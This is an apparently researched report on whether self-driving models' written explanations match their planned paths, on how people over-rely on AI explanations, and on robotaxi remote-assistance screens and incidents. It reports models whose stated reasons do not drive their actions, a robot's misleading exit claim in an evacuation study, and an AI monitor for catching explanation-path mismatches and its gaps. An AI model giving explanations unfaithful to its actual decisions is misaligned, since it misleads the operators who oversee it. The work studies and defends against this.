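Manalu and colleagues ran similar tests on recorded drives. They edited each model's explanation in several ways and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

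| Model | Explanation deleted (metres) | Decision rewritten (metres) | Cameras blanked (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |

(The figures are averages along the whole path. ORION's come from a different set of drives.)

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether any text was present than on what the text meant. Rewriting ORION's decision, for example by reversing it, had no more effect than paraphrasing it, which is consistent with the result in the simulator.

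The content of the explanation mattered most in Alpamayo 1.5, where its largest effect was still only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This is a harsh comparison, because few changes could affect a driving model more than losing all camera input. By the end of the path, the rewritten decision had moved the car an extra 2.1 metres on average, which is enough to matter on a road.

By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's explanation had barely more effect than rewording it. This may be because the text normally repeats what the model has already taken from the images, so the path changes only when someone makes the text conflict with them. If so, the displayed reason may be accurate on an ordinary drive even though it didn't produce the path.

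The evidence on Alpamayo 1.5 is not entirely consistent. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's explanation with contradictory ones and found no change in its path. But they tried this on only one scene, so the larger experiments deserve more weight.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that each explanation had identified as important from the scene. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the object, but the path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's original explanation described moving right to avoid a stopped truck. The new one described moving left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

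### How often text and path disagree

In the same study, Manalu and colleagues selected unedited explanations that mentioned going left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of drives. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155, no better than chance.

That result may make Alpamayo 1.5 look worse than it is. A car that moves slightly left round an obstacle on a road that bends right will still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's paths for left and right typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests that many were proper turns and easier to classify.

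Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) deal with this problem in *Drive the Thoughts* by comparing the path with the lane. They collected 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations reconstructed from real drives. Two of the researchers judged whether each explanation was true of the scene, logical and safe to follow. A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they described something that wasn't there or that the pictures didn't support. Explanations for keeping in lane were sound in 61 of 75 cases, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

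Of the 100 sound explanations, 26 did not match the path, so 74 of the original 150, or about half, had both a sound explanation and a path that followed it. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rate on ordinary journeys could be quite different. One person also did most of the labelling.

The mismatches were still useful as a warning, because seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that uses another AI model to compare each explanation with the path. It worked better when they gave it the car's position relative to its lane as well as the raw path, but false alarms were still common. Even a monitor that caught every mismatch would miss the two unsafe paths that matched their explanations.

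A change in the explanation may be another warning sign. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA gave Alpamayo-R1 images with added noise, fog or extreme lighting in 1,996 scenarios. When the explanation changed, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. Fog could alter the explanation and the path independently, so this doesn't show that the explanation controlled the path, but a monitor could still use the change as a warning.

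Asking the model follow-up questions would be a weaker check. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models what was affecting a car, with questions such as whether it would have stopped if a traffic light had been red. Across the models, the correlation between wrong answers and inaccurate planned paths was close to zero. Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth most accurate paths but answered only 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may have lowered its score.

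A company that puts a model's sentence on an operator's screen could label the sentence "Generated description" unless tests on that model have shown that the planned path follows it. The screen should show the planned path beside the sentence, so that the operator can at least see when the two disagree.

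## How people respond to wrong or empty explanations

Some bad explanations will pass a developer's tests and reach an operator's screen. An operator who doesn't recognise a bad explanation may approve a wrong decision. Those who do can ignore it, but they may also start to doubt a vehicle that is driving well. Only a few experiments have studied this with vehicles or robots, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, image recognition and puzzles.

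### Following a robot that has already made a mistake

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues gave online participants a reason to doubt a robot by having it lead them in a figure of eight round some cubicles on the way to a meeting room in a simulated office. The screen then announced an emergency and started a countdown. A crowd ran towards an exit on the left, while the robot pointed to one on the right. About 60 people saw each of four messages, and the result for a robot with no message came from an earlier experiment.

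| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The researchers conclude in their abstract that explanations make people more likely to follow a robot even when they contain no information, but their data don't establish this. The increases from 12% to 22% and 25% were not statistically significant, and the plain request isn't an explanation. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a real effect of that size.

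The message about the closest exit had the largest effect, but it was misleading because both exits were the same distance away. Participants couldn't check this before choosing, much as a remote assistant can't check "Free width 0.55 m" without a camera picture. A longer message about the robot's training and camera persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

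People can also believe a robot over another person. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted someone's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot whether its communication was low or high in transparency, and they most often assumed the person had misremembered or overlooked something.

### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

People are much less forgiving when they can see that an explanation is wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each participant saw every scene three times, with identical driving but a different explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian in one scene, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another explanation gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third also gave the wrong action,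 "Merging right".

| Average rating (0–10) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The share of ratings in which people preferred to rely on the car instead of taking control fell from about 37% to 24% and then 16%. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrongly described action would have caused a crash. Participants evidently treated a mistake in the explanation as evidence about the driving. That is sensible if the same software drives the car and writes the explanations, but if a separate model writes them, it could lead an operator to take over needlessly.

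The ratings came from passengers who never had to take control. They saw each scene three times, which made the mistakes in the explanations easier to notice. More importantly for operators, the car always drove correctly, so the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation helps people catch a bad decision.

### Experienced people checking a machine's decisions

Two studies from 2026 used tasks closer to an operator's job. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people who had experience with AI, but were not trained drone operators, to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software's verdict was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the verdicts, another could use a dashboard of explanations, and the third could question a chatbot that summarised the same evidence in sentences.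 Participants gave an answer before and after using the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the chatbot group scored barely above the 70% that someone would get by accepting every verdict. People without explanations scored lower because they often rejected correct verdicts, but they were far better at keeping a correct answer when the software was wrong. The three groups differed significantly on every measure in the table, but the researchers don't report a direct test of the chatbot against the dashboard.

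In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) worked with four experienced marine officers supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system. The system's planner gives each possible route penalties for collision risk, breaking navigation rules, and departing from the intended speed or course, then chooses the route with the lowest total. The display compares this route with an alternative and shows the factor on which the chosen route has the greatest advantage.

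Suppose the chosen route has penalties of 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the course, while the alternative has penalties of 6 and 3, for totals of 7 and 9. The display gives the lower collision risk as the reason for the choice and omits that the chosen route strays further from the course. This explanation is true, and even faithful to the system's calculation, but it gives only the case for the system's choice. An officer who wanted to challenge the decision would also need to know its largest disadvantage.

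The officers found that the comparisons helped them understand the system's objectives, especially with several ships nearby, but the explanations could also add to their workload. The simulated planner always had the exact positions of the other ships, so the officers never had to reject a manoeuvre based on a missed or misplaced ship. With only four people, the study is useful for developing the display but can't show whether the display prevents mistakes.

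### True statements that support a wrong diagnosis

The best evidence on wrong decisions comes from medicine. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which an AI model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestions were right 70% of the time and came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, but not how faithfully it reflected the model's reasoning.

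Across all the X-rays, no type of explanation significantly changed accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, people were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Largely correct explanations were the most misleading. With them, people were 10.1% more likely to accept a wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

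The delivery robot's "Stopped for pedestrian" is this kind of explanation, because the pedestrian really is there.

Text and a heat map together worked best when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When explanations and suggestions did not match in this way, accuracy was about four points lower, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding a heat map is therefore useful only if the system's explanations tend to be poor when its suggestions are wrong.

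The participants' preferences did not reveal the problem. Participants ranked written explanations highest and heat maps lowest, below no explanation at all. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions.

A bad explanation may also make people reject good advice. In Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues' *Explanations considered harmful*, 22 students solved logic puzzles with help from a simulated chatbot. When the chatbot's answer was right, the students were less accurate if its explanation was irrelevant to the puzzle, but not significantly less confident. But the relevant and irrelevant explanations accompanied different puzzles, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

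### Heat maps and similar pictures

Studies of image recognition show why heat maps do little to expose mistakes. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in a new picture. Everyone could study 12 similar pictures with the classifier's results, and half the participants also saw heat maps for those pictures.

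People with heat maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. Answering "yes" to all 14 pictures would have scored 71%, although participants had no way of knowing that. Even people with the maps did worse than chance on pictures that the classifier got wrong. Overall, participants expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on 43% of the pictures.

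The maps did change what people noticed. When asked what the classifier responded to, participants with maps mostly named parts of the animal, such as its legs or outline, while those without maps more often mentioned the background, colour or picture quality. A heat map has no good way to highlight poor lighting across a whole picture, so an operator who relies on one may overlook lighting as a cause.

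*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heat maps with examples by asking 320 lay participants whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, while others saw the three most similar training pictures with that label. One type of heat map came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and uses no information from the classifier.

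| Added to the label and confidence | Everyday pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heat map unrelated to the classifier was about as useful as Grad-CAM. Both usually highlighted the main object, whether the label was right or wrong, so neither gave people much reason to disagree.

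Similar example pictures could reveal the classifier's mistake if people recognised how they differed from the picture being labelled. When the classifier labelled a bird called a bee eater as a lorikeet, the examples showed blue and orange markings that the bee eater lacked. But when it labelled a Bernese mountain dog as a Gordon setter, the examples looked almost the same as the dog to a non-expert, which made the wrong label seem plausible.

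The figures for dogs include pictures that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. On ordinary photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, people who were shown similar pictures scored 82.9% on dogs, higher than any other group. If a delivery robot's operators were shown past obstacles that the software had correctly classified as solid, the flapping plastic sheet could stand out. The same method would be a poor way to help operators tell ice from wet pavement.

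Mathematical scores are not a safe way to choose between heat maps. Kares and colleagues asked 166 technology graduates to use maps to estimate how often a classifier would be right. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation, and 21.3 with LIME, a method that highlights whole sections of a picture. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. Better mathematical scores sometimes went with worse estimates, as they did for LIME maps on one measure of faithfulness. Every participant had a map, so the study ranks the methods but cannot show that any of them helped.

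Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that people more readily accept a saliency map that covers too much of a picture than one that covers too little of the object. Operators might therefore accept a highlight that spreads from a pallet onto a plastic sheet, even though the extra area is the mistake.

### Why bad explanations persuade people

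People may accept a bad explanation because they take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) supports this with research in which people did not judge each explanation by its content. The X-ray results are consistent with this account, since people thought the model was more accurate when it came with text. The car ratings are too, since visibly bad explanations lowered confidence in the driving.

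People may also accept an explanation because it matches what they already think or want. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people in a simulated car followed directions after learning that wrong suggestions would point the opposite way. They often struggled when they knew a suggestion was wrong but it seemed to lead where they wanted to go.

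A third possibility is that people accept advice because checking it takes effort. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people with expertise in scheduling. When the software explained its advice, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, but the amount of advice they accepted did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that the explanation served as reassurance, which is plausible, but the participants might also have read it properly and agreed with it.

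These accounts make different predictions, so experiments can separate them:

| Change to the experiment | Sign of competence | Agreement with own view | Effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reason with empty words | Still persuades | Persuades if the advice suits the person | Persuades no more than advice alone |
| Record a different answer from the person first | Still persuades | Loses its effect | Persuades if checking is hard |
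| Pay more for right answers | Little change | Little change | Less overreliance |

The evacuation experiment's test of empty explanations was inconclusive, but its informative message worked twice as well as the plain request, so content clearly mattered. The drone experiment recorded people's own answers first, and many people then abandoned correct ones. Agreement with their own view can't explain why they switched, although it may matter in other cases. Neither experiment varied the reward for being right.

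### When explanations make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether overreliance depends on the effort needed to check the AI. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, in line with earlier research. They did reduce it on harder mazes, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the researchers made explanations easier to understand or paid more for right answers.

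The effect of payment suggests that people don't simply take any explanation as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a meal gains little from a list of calories for each ingredient, because those figures are also hard to judge.

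A simplified version of their reasoning is that a check is worth making if:

**Time to check < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × time lost by accepting it**

Suppose one in 20 of a delivery robot's suggestions is wrong, each mistake wastes ten minutes of the assistant's time, and a check would catch four out of five mistakes. The check would save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 seconds per suggestion. Comparing a measured line with the edge of a plastic sheet might take three seconds, which is worthwhile, but reading a paragraph and searching the video for evidence might take 30 seconds, which is longer than the time saved.

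If only one suggestion in 200 is wrong, the average saving falls to 2.4 seconds, and even the quick check takes more time than it saves. This may be one reason people examine reliable software less closely. But the calculation includes only the assistant's time, and the same mistake could do far more harm to a pedestrian. A company may therefore need to require checks that a busy assistant would reasonably skip.

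The effort account also fits the results for similar pictures. These pictures helped when people could see the difference between two birds, but not when they needed to know dog breeds. In the X-ray experiment, checking a written explanation still required people to read the X-ray.

The maze result shows that explanations can reduce overreliance, but it is a favourable case because anyone can trace a route through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. A remote assistant's camera may not show the evidence needed to check an explanation, or the evidence may disappear before the assistant finds it.

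Designers can instead force people to think, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people accept correct advice less often. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A forced pause might suit a decision to send a robot past a child, but it would be a nuisance on every request and could be dangerous when an operator must answer a vehicle quickly.

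### Formats that help people reject a wrong decision

Written reasons need the most caution. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made tutoring decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, whereas highlighting the relevant passages did not. Highlighting may help because it keeps people looking at the original material, but it did not make them significantly better at resisting wrong suggestions.

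Showing people an alternative answer is also not enough to stop them from following a wrong AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on questions where an AI had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its two leading answers were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% for people working alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They adopted the AI's suggestion in 61% of these cases.

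| Format | Result when the system was wrong | Use for operators |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason alone | Increased overreliance in medicine and tutoring | Put it beside independent evidence |
| Chatbot | People abandoned most of their right answers | Keep it for reviewing incidents until tests show it is safe |
| Heat map alone | Did little to reveal mistakes | Leave it to developers |
| Text with heat map | Better than text alone in medicine | Test it with convincing reasons for wrong decisions |
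| Similar pictures | Helped if people could see the difference | Use them for objects that operators recognise easily |
| Comparison with another route | Not yet tested on wrong decisions | Show disadvantages as well as advantages |

On this evidence, the best display for an operator puts a specific claim next to something that could prove it wrong, such as the measured gap drawn on the delivery robot's camera picture. None of the experiments here tested this display with remote assistants, but it makes mistakes easy to find and doesn't require the operator to distrust the software in general.

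### From lay participants to operators

Expertise gives some protection against wrong or empty explanations, but not much. The doctors and medical students, despite their training, accepted more wrong suggestions when they saw written explanations. In the tutoring study, tutors and lay participants did not differ significantly in overreliance when they saw only the written reasoning. Eleven machine-learning researchers repeated the everyday-picture task and, like the lay participants, did better with similar pictures than with Grad-CAM (76.7% versus 68.0%). The group was too small to measure the difference well, but familiarity with heat maps evidently didn't make the maps more useful.

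Skill at the task itself may matter more. In the puzzle experiment, misleading explanations harmed weaker students more than stronger ones. An experienced remote assistant may immediately recognise loose plastic and ignore a confidently worded explanation that calls it a solid obstacle, but could be as easily misled as a novice when judging an unfamiliar sensor fault.

Overreliance could be worse on the job than in these experiments. The software was wrong 30% of the time in the X-ray and drone studies, which gave people frequent reminders to check. An operator who sees one wrong suggestion in a thousand has less reason to stay alert. The X-ray participants also spent about 40 seconds on each picture, while an operator may have to answer before a pedestrian reaches the robot.

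Findings from lay participants are more useful for ruling out a display than for approving one. A format that worked in tasks with mazes or birds is worth trying, but that success is not enough reason to rely on it. If written reasons mislead doctors who have time to study the evidence, a company should assume that they can mislead its operators too.

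## Remote assistance screens and the robotaxi incidents

Self-driving companies publish little about the screens their remote staff use. Some of the fullest accounts are in letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about their remote operations. The record of failures is also thin. It includes a wrong answer about a school bus, a crash in which remote staff connected to a car that was dragging a woman along the road, and three low-speed collisions under remote control.

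### What assistants see and may answer

Aurora runs driverless lorries. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes specialists who advise a lorry when it meets something like an unusual road closure, but who can't steer or brake it. If nobody answers, the lorry should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. Letters from five other companies describe these arrangements:

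| Company | What reaches the assistant | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Motional | Outside cameras and sensors, the situation, and the vehicle's proposed plan | Approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes |
| May Mobility | Driving choices that the vehicle proposes | Approve a choice or suggest one |
| Zoox | What the software sees and hears, and what it intends to do | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
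| Waymo | A specific request | Answer it, check whether a car is empty or clean, or suggest a path |
| Tesla | A request from the software or a rider | Advise, change the route, nudge the car a short way, reboot it or, as a last resort, drive it |

Remote assistants at Motional and Zoox can see what the vehicle plans to do, so they have some idea of what will happen if they approve it. They would know much less if they saw only a question.

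Waymo's assistants wait in a pool until the system matches one of them with a request. They aren't assigned to particular cars, so they usually know nothing about what happened before the request. About 70 are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, although some of the cars will be parked or charging. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". This is plausible for a simple question but leaves little time to judge a busy street, since people in earlier research needed at least 7 seconds of video to reproduce a traffic layout.

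According to Waymo, its cars resolve most requests by themselves before anyone answers. If so, the requests that people do answer are probably harder than average. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, and suspends them immediately after a mistake until they have retrained. The prospect of suspension should encourage care, but being timed could discourage assistants from taking a second look at a doubtful picture.

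All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote assistants help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

Published guidelines cover screen layout more than what to ask operators. *Remote Operation in a Modern Context* (Lindgren and Larsson Vahlberg, 2023), a master's thesis done with the Swedish lorry company Einride, found no established best practice and proposed six guidelines of its own. They cover which information to prioritise, layout, coding (such as colours and symbols), feedback, interaction and trust. The thesis's prototype spreads the camera views over three screens, with the most important video in the centre. Operators can shrink the event log and cargo details when they don't need them, and a dashboard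 banner alerts them when they need to act.

The banner would also suit a remote assistant, because it puts the request where the operator is already looking. But the thesis is mainly about one person driving one lorry, and its tests used a simulation. The thesis also describes a public transport workstation, designed by Kettwich and colleagues, that better matches an assistant's job. It has three screens of video, three more for details, disturbances and a map, and a touchscreen for setting waypoints. Neither layout prevents a designer from wording the assistant's questions badly.

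### How old the picture is

Markey's office also collected latency figures. The last column below shows how far a car travelling at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, would move during the reported latency.

| Company | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Distance at 35 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual | 100–140 | 1.6–2.2 |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 7.8 |
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 | 2.3 |
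| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | 3.9 |
| Nuro | 200 | 3.1 |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 | 4.7 |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 | 1.3 |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 5.2 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | – |

A Waymo assistant in the Philippines watching a car moving at 35 mph therefore sees it about 3.9 metres behind its true position. The car travels about another 3.9 metres before the assistant's answer arrives.

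The latency figures are not strictly comparable. Waymo reports medians, while others report averages or worst cases. Waymo also defines latency as the time it takes to send information between the car and the assistant, which may leave out the time it takes to compress the video and display it.

Markey's office concludes that each company has set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard gives a limit for remote assistance. Waymo and Zoox argue that latency matters less for assistance because the vehicle's software keeps driving.

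They are right about fractions of a second, but an assistant also needs time to think. A car at 35 mph travels 78 metres in the five seconds an answer might take, so 250 milliseconds of latency is a small part of the delay. Many vehicles are standing still when they request help, but the people around them are still moving. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in 250 milliseconds and 15 metres in five seconds. An answer such as "nobody is crossing", unlike "that is a school bus", may no longer be true when it arrives, so the vehicle has to check it again at the moment it moves off.

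### Austin: "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop-sign arms were extended. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while children were boarding, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

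An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

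The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars had prompted the question. The preliminary report gives no reason for either the question or the answer. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

Several explanations fit the record. The display may have failed to show the lights, for example because the video had frozen or was too coarse, or because a still picture caught a flashing lamp while it was dark. Or the assistant may have misread a clear picture. Four drivers had gone past the bus, which could suggest that it wasn't loading. The assistant may also have taken "signals" to mean indicators, or pressed the wrong button. The question also covered two points, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

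To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the exact picture on the assistant's screen, the time the assistant answered, and the assistant's own account. May Mobility records its assistants' screens, so it would have the picture, but it doesn't keep the vehicle's raw data after a session. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction but didn't say whether the log includes the picture.

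Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether high latency had made the information out of date. Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines can't explain this answer, because the assistant was in Michigan. Ordinary latency is also an unlikely cause, because a delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide stop arms that were still out when the car drove past. A frozen picture might have hidden them.

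Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a feature that moves a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. The correction could not have prevented the mistake in January if the car moved off because of the assistant's answer.

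A Waymo passed another Austin school bus on January 14. The NTSB added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the NTSB may not explain the answer before 2027.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

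The correction evidently didn't end the problem, but NHTSA's finding does not show that the problem got worse, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period after the correction lasted nearly a year. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents, and until it reports, outsiders won't know how many involved an assistant's answer.

### San Francisco: two clips that ended too soon

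On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing, and the impact threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in two reports that Cruise commissioned. Cruise's remote assistants were contractors at a centre in Arizona.

| Time after the car hit her | In the street | At Cruise |
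|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car is travelling at 18.6 mph; its software records a side impact | |
| 1.8 seconds | The car stops, then starts to pull over | |
| Within seconds | | Assistants receive a three-second clip of the collision |
| Within 5 seconds | The car is still moving, with the woman beneath it | Assistants have slightly delayed live video and sound |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops after dragging her about 6 metres | |
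| 3 minutes | | Assistants receive a 14-second clip |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews ask the assistants, through the car, to keep it still | |
| 20 minutes | | The incident team rates the crash as minor |
| 2 hours | | The incident team rates it as major |
| 6.3 hours | | A crisis team message states that the car had moved with the woman beneath it |

Neither clip included the dragging, so people who relied on them could see the collision but not what the car did afterwards. But according to interview notes, the assistants on the live connection described seeing a "ped flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps while the car was pulling over.

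The incident team nevertheless rated the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". Koopman found no explanation for that description. Nobody had told the crisis team about the dragging, which it discovered when it opened data from the assistance centre early the next morning. A bystander called the emergency services, and the centre apparently never did.

It is still unclear exactly what the assistants saw. Mathews (2024) reports in the Fortune article *In a single night…* that each worked at three computer screens. Cruise staff interviewed two of them about a week after the crash, but Cruise had laid both off by the time the outside lawyers wanted to speak to them, so the lawyers had to use a Cruise employee's notes. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the accounts don't establish whether an assistant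 was looking at that view.

A better screen would probably not have prevented the dragging. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Assistants who connected five seconds after the impact had less than four seconds to understand the scene and act before the car stopped for good. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance after the collision, and that no vehicle should move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. An assistant's screen could support this with a message such as "Pedestrian last seen at front bumper; not located".

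The problems with the clips and the handover are easier to blame on the display and the procedures around it. A replay of a collision should continue to the present moment or show clearly where it ends. The assistants' crash report form could ask whether the car hit a person, whether anyone knows where that person is, and whether the car moved afterwards. Those answers would have been more useful to the crisis team than a severity rating, and they take no longer to give.

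The response went better after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in early 2026. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. However, Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its cars should pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an operator confirms the collision. Waymo didn't explain in the letter how a car would make sure nobody was underneath it before moving.

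### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA.

In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had passengers and that both monitors were behind the wheel. It is unclear why the monitors didn't drive the cars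 themselves or brake in time.

In the third crash, in Houston in May 2026, a car had stopped on a dead-end road. While a remote operator was helping it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and then hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, causing minor damage.

The published details don't include what the remote drivers could see, how old their video was, or whether any of them noticed the obstacle. Latency could have contributed to the faster crashes. With an assumed delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 9 mph would travel 2 metres between an obstacle's appearance and the start of braking, even if the driver reacted instantly. At 2 mph it would travel less than half a metre, so a camera that couldn't see into the grass is a more likely explanation for the Houston crash. Difficulty judging depth on flat video may explain the impacts with the kerb and the fence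 in July, but the record would look similar if the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

Crash reports include only collisions, so Electrek's point that every remote intervention in them ended in one does not show how often remote driving succeeds. Tesla has not disclosed how many times its staff have taken control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The crashes are also hard to count, because Tesla marked the operator as "remote" only in the Houston report. The public learned about the other two when the company stopped redacting its written descriptions.

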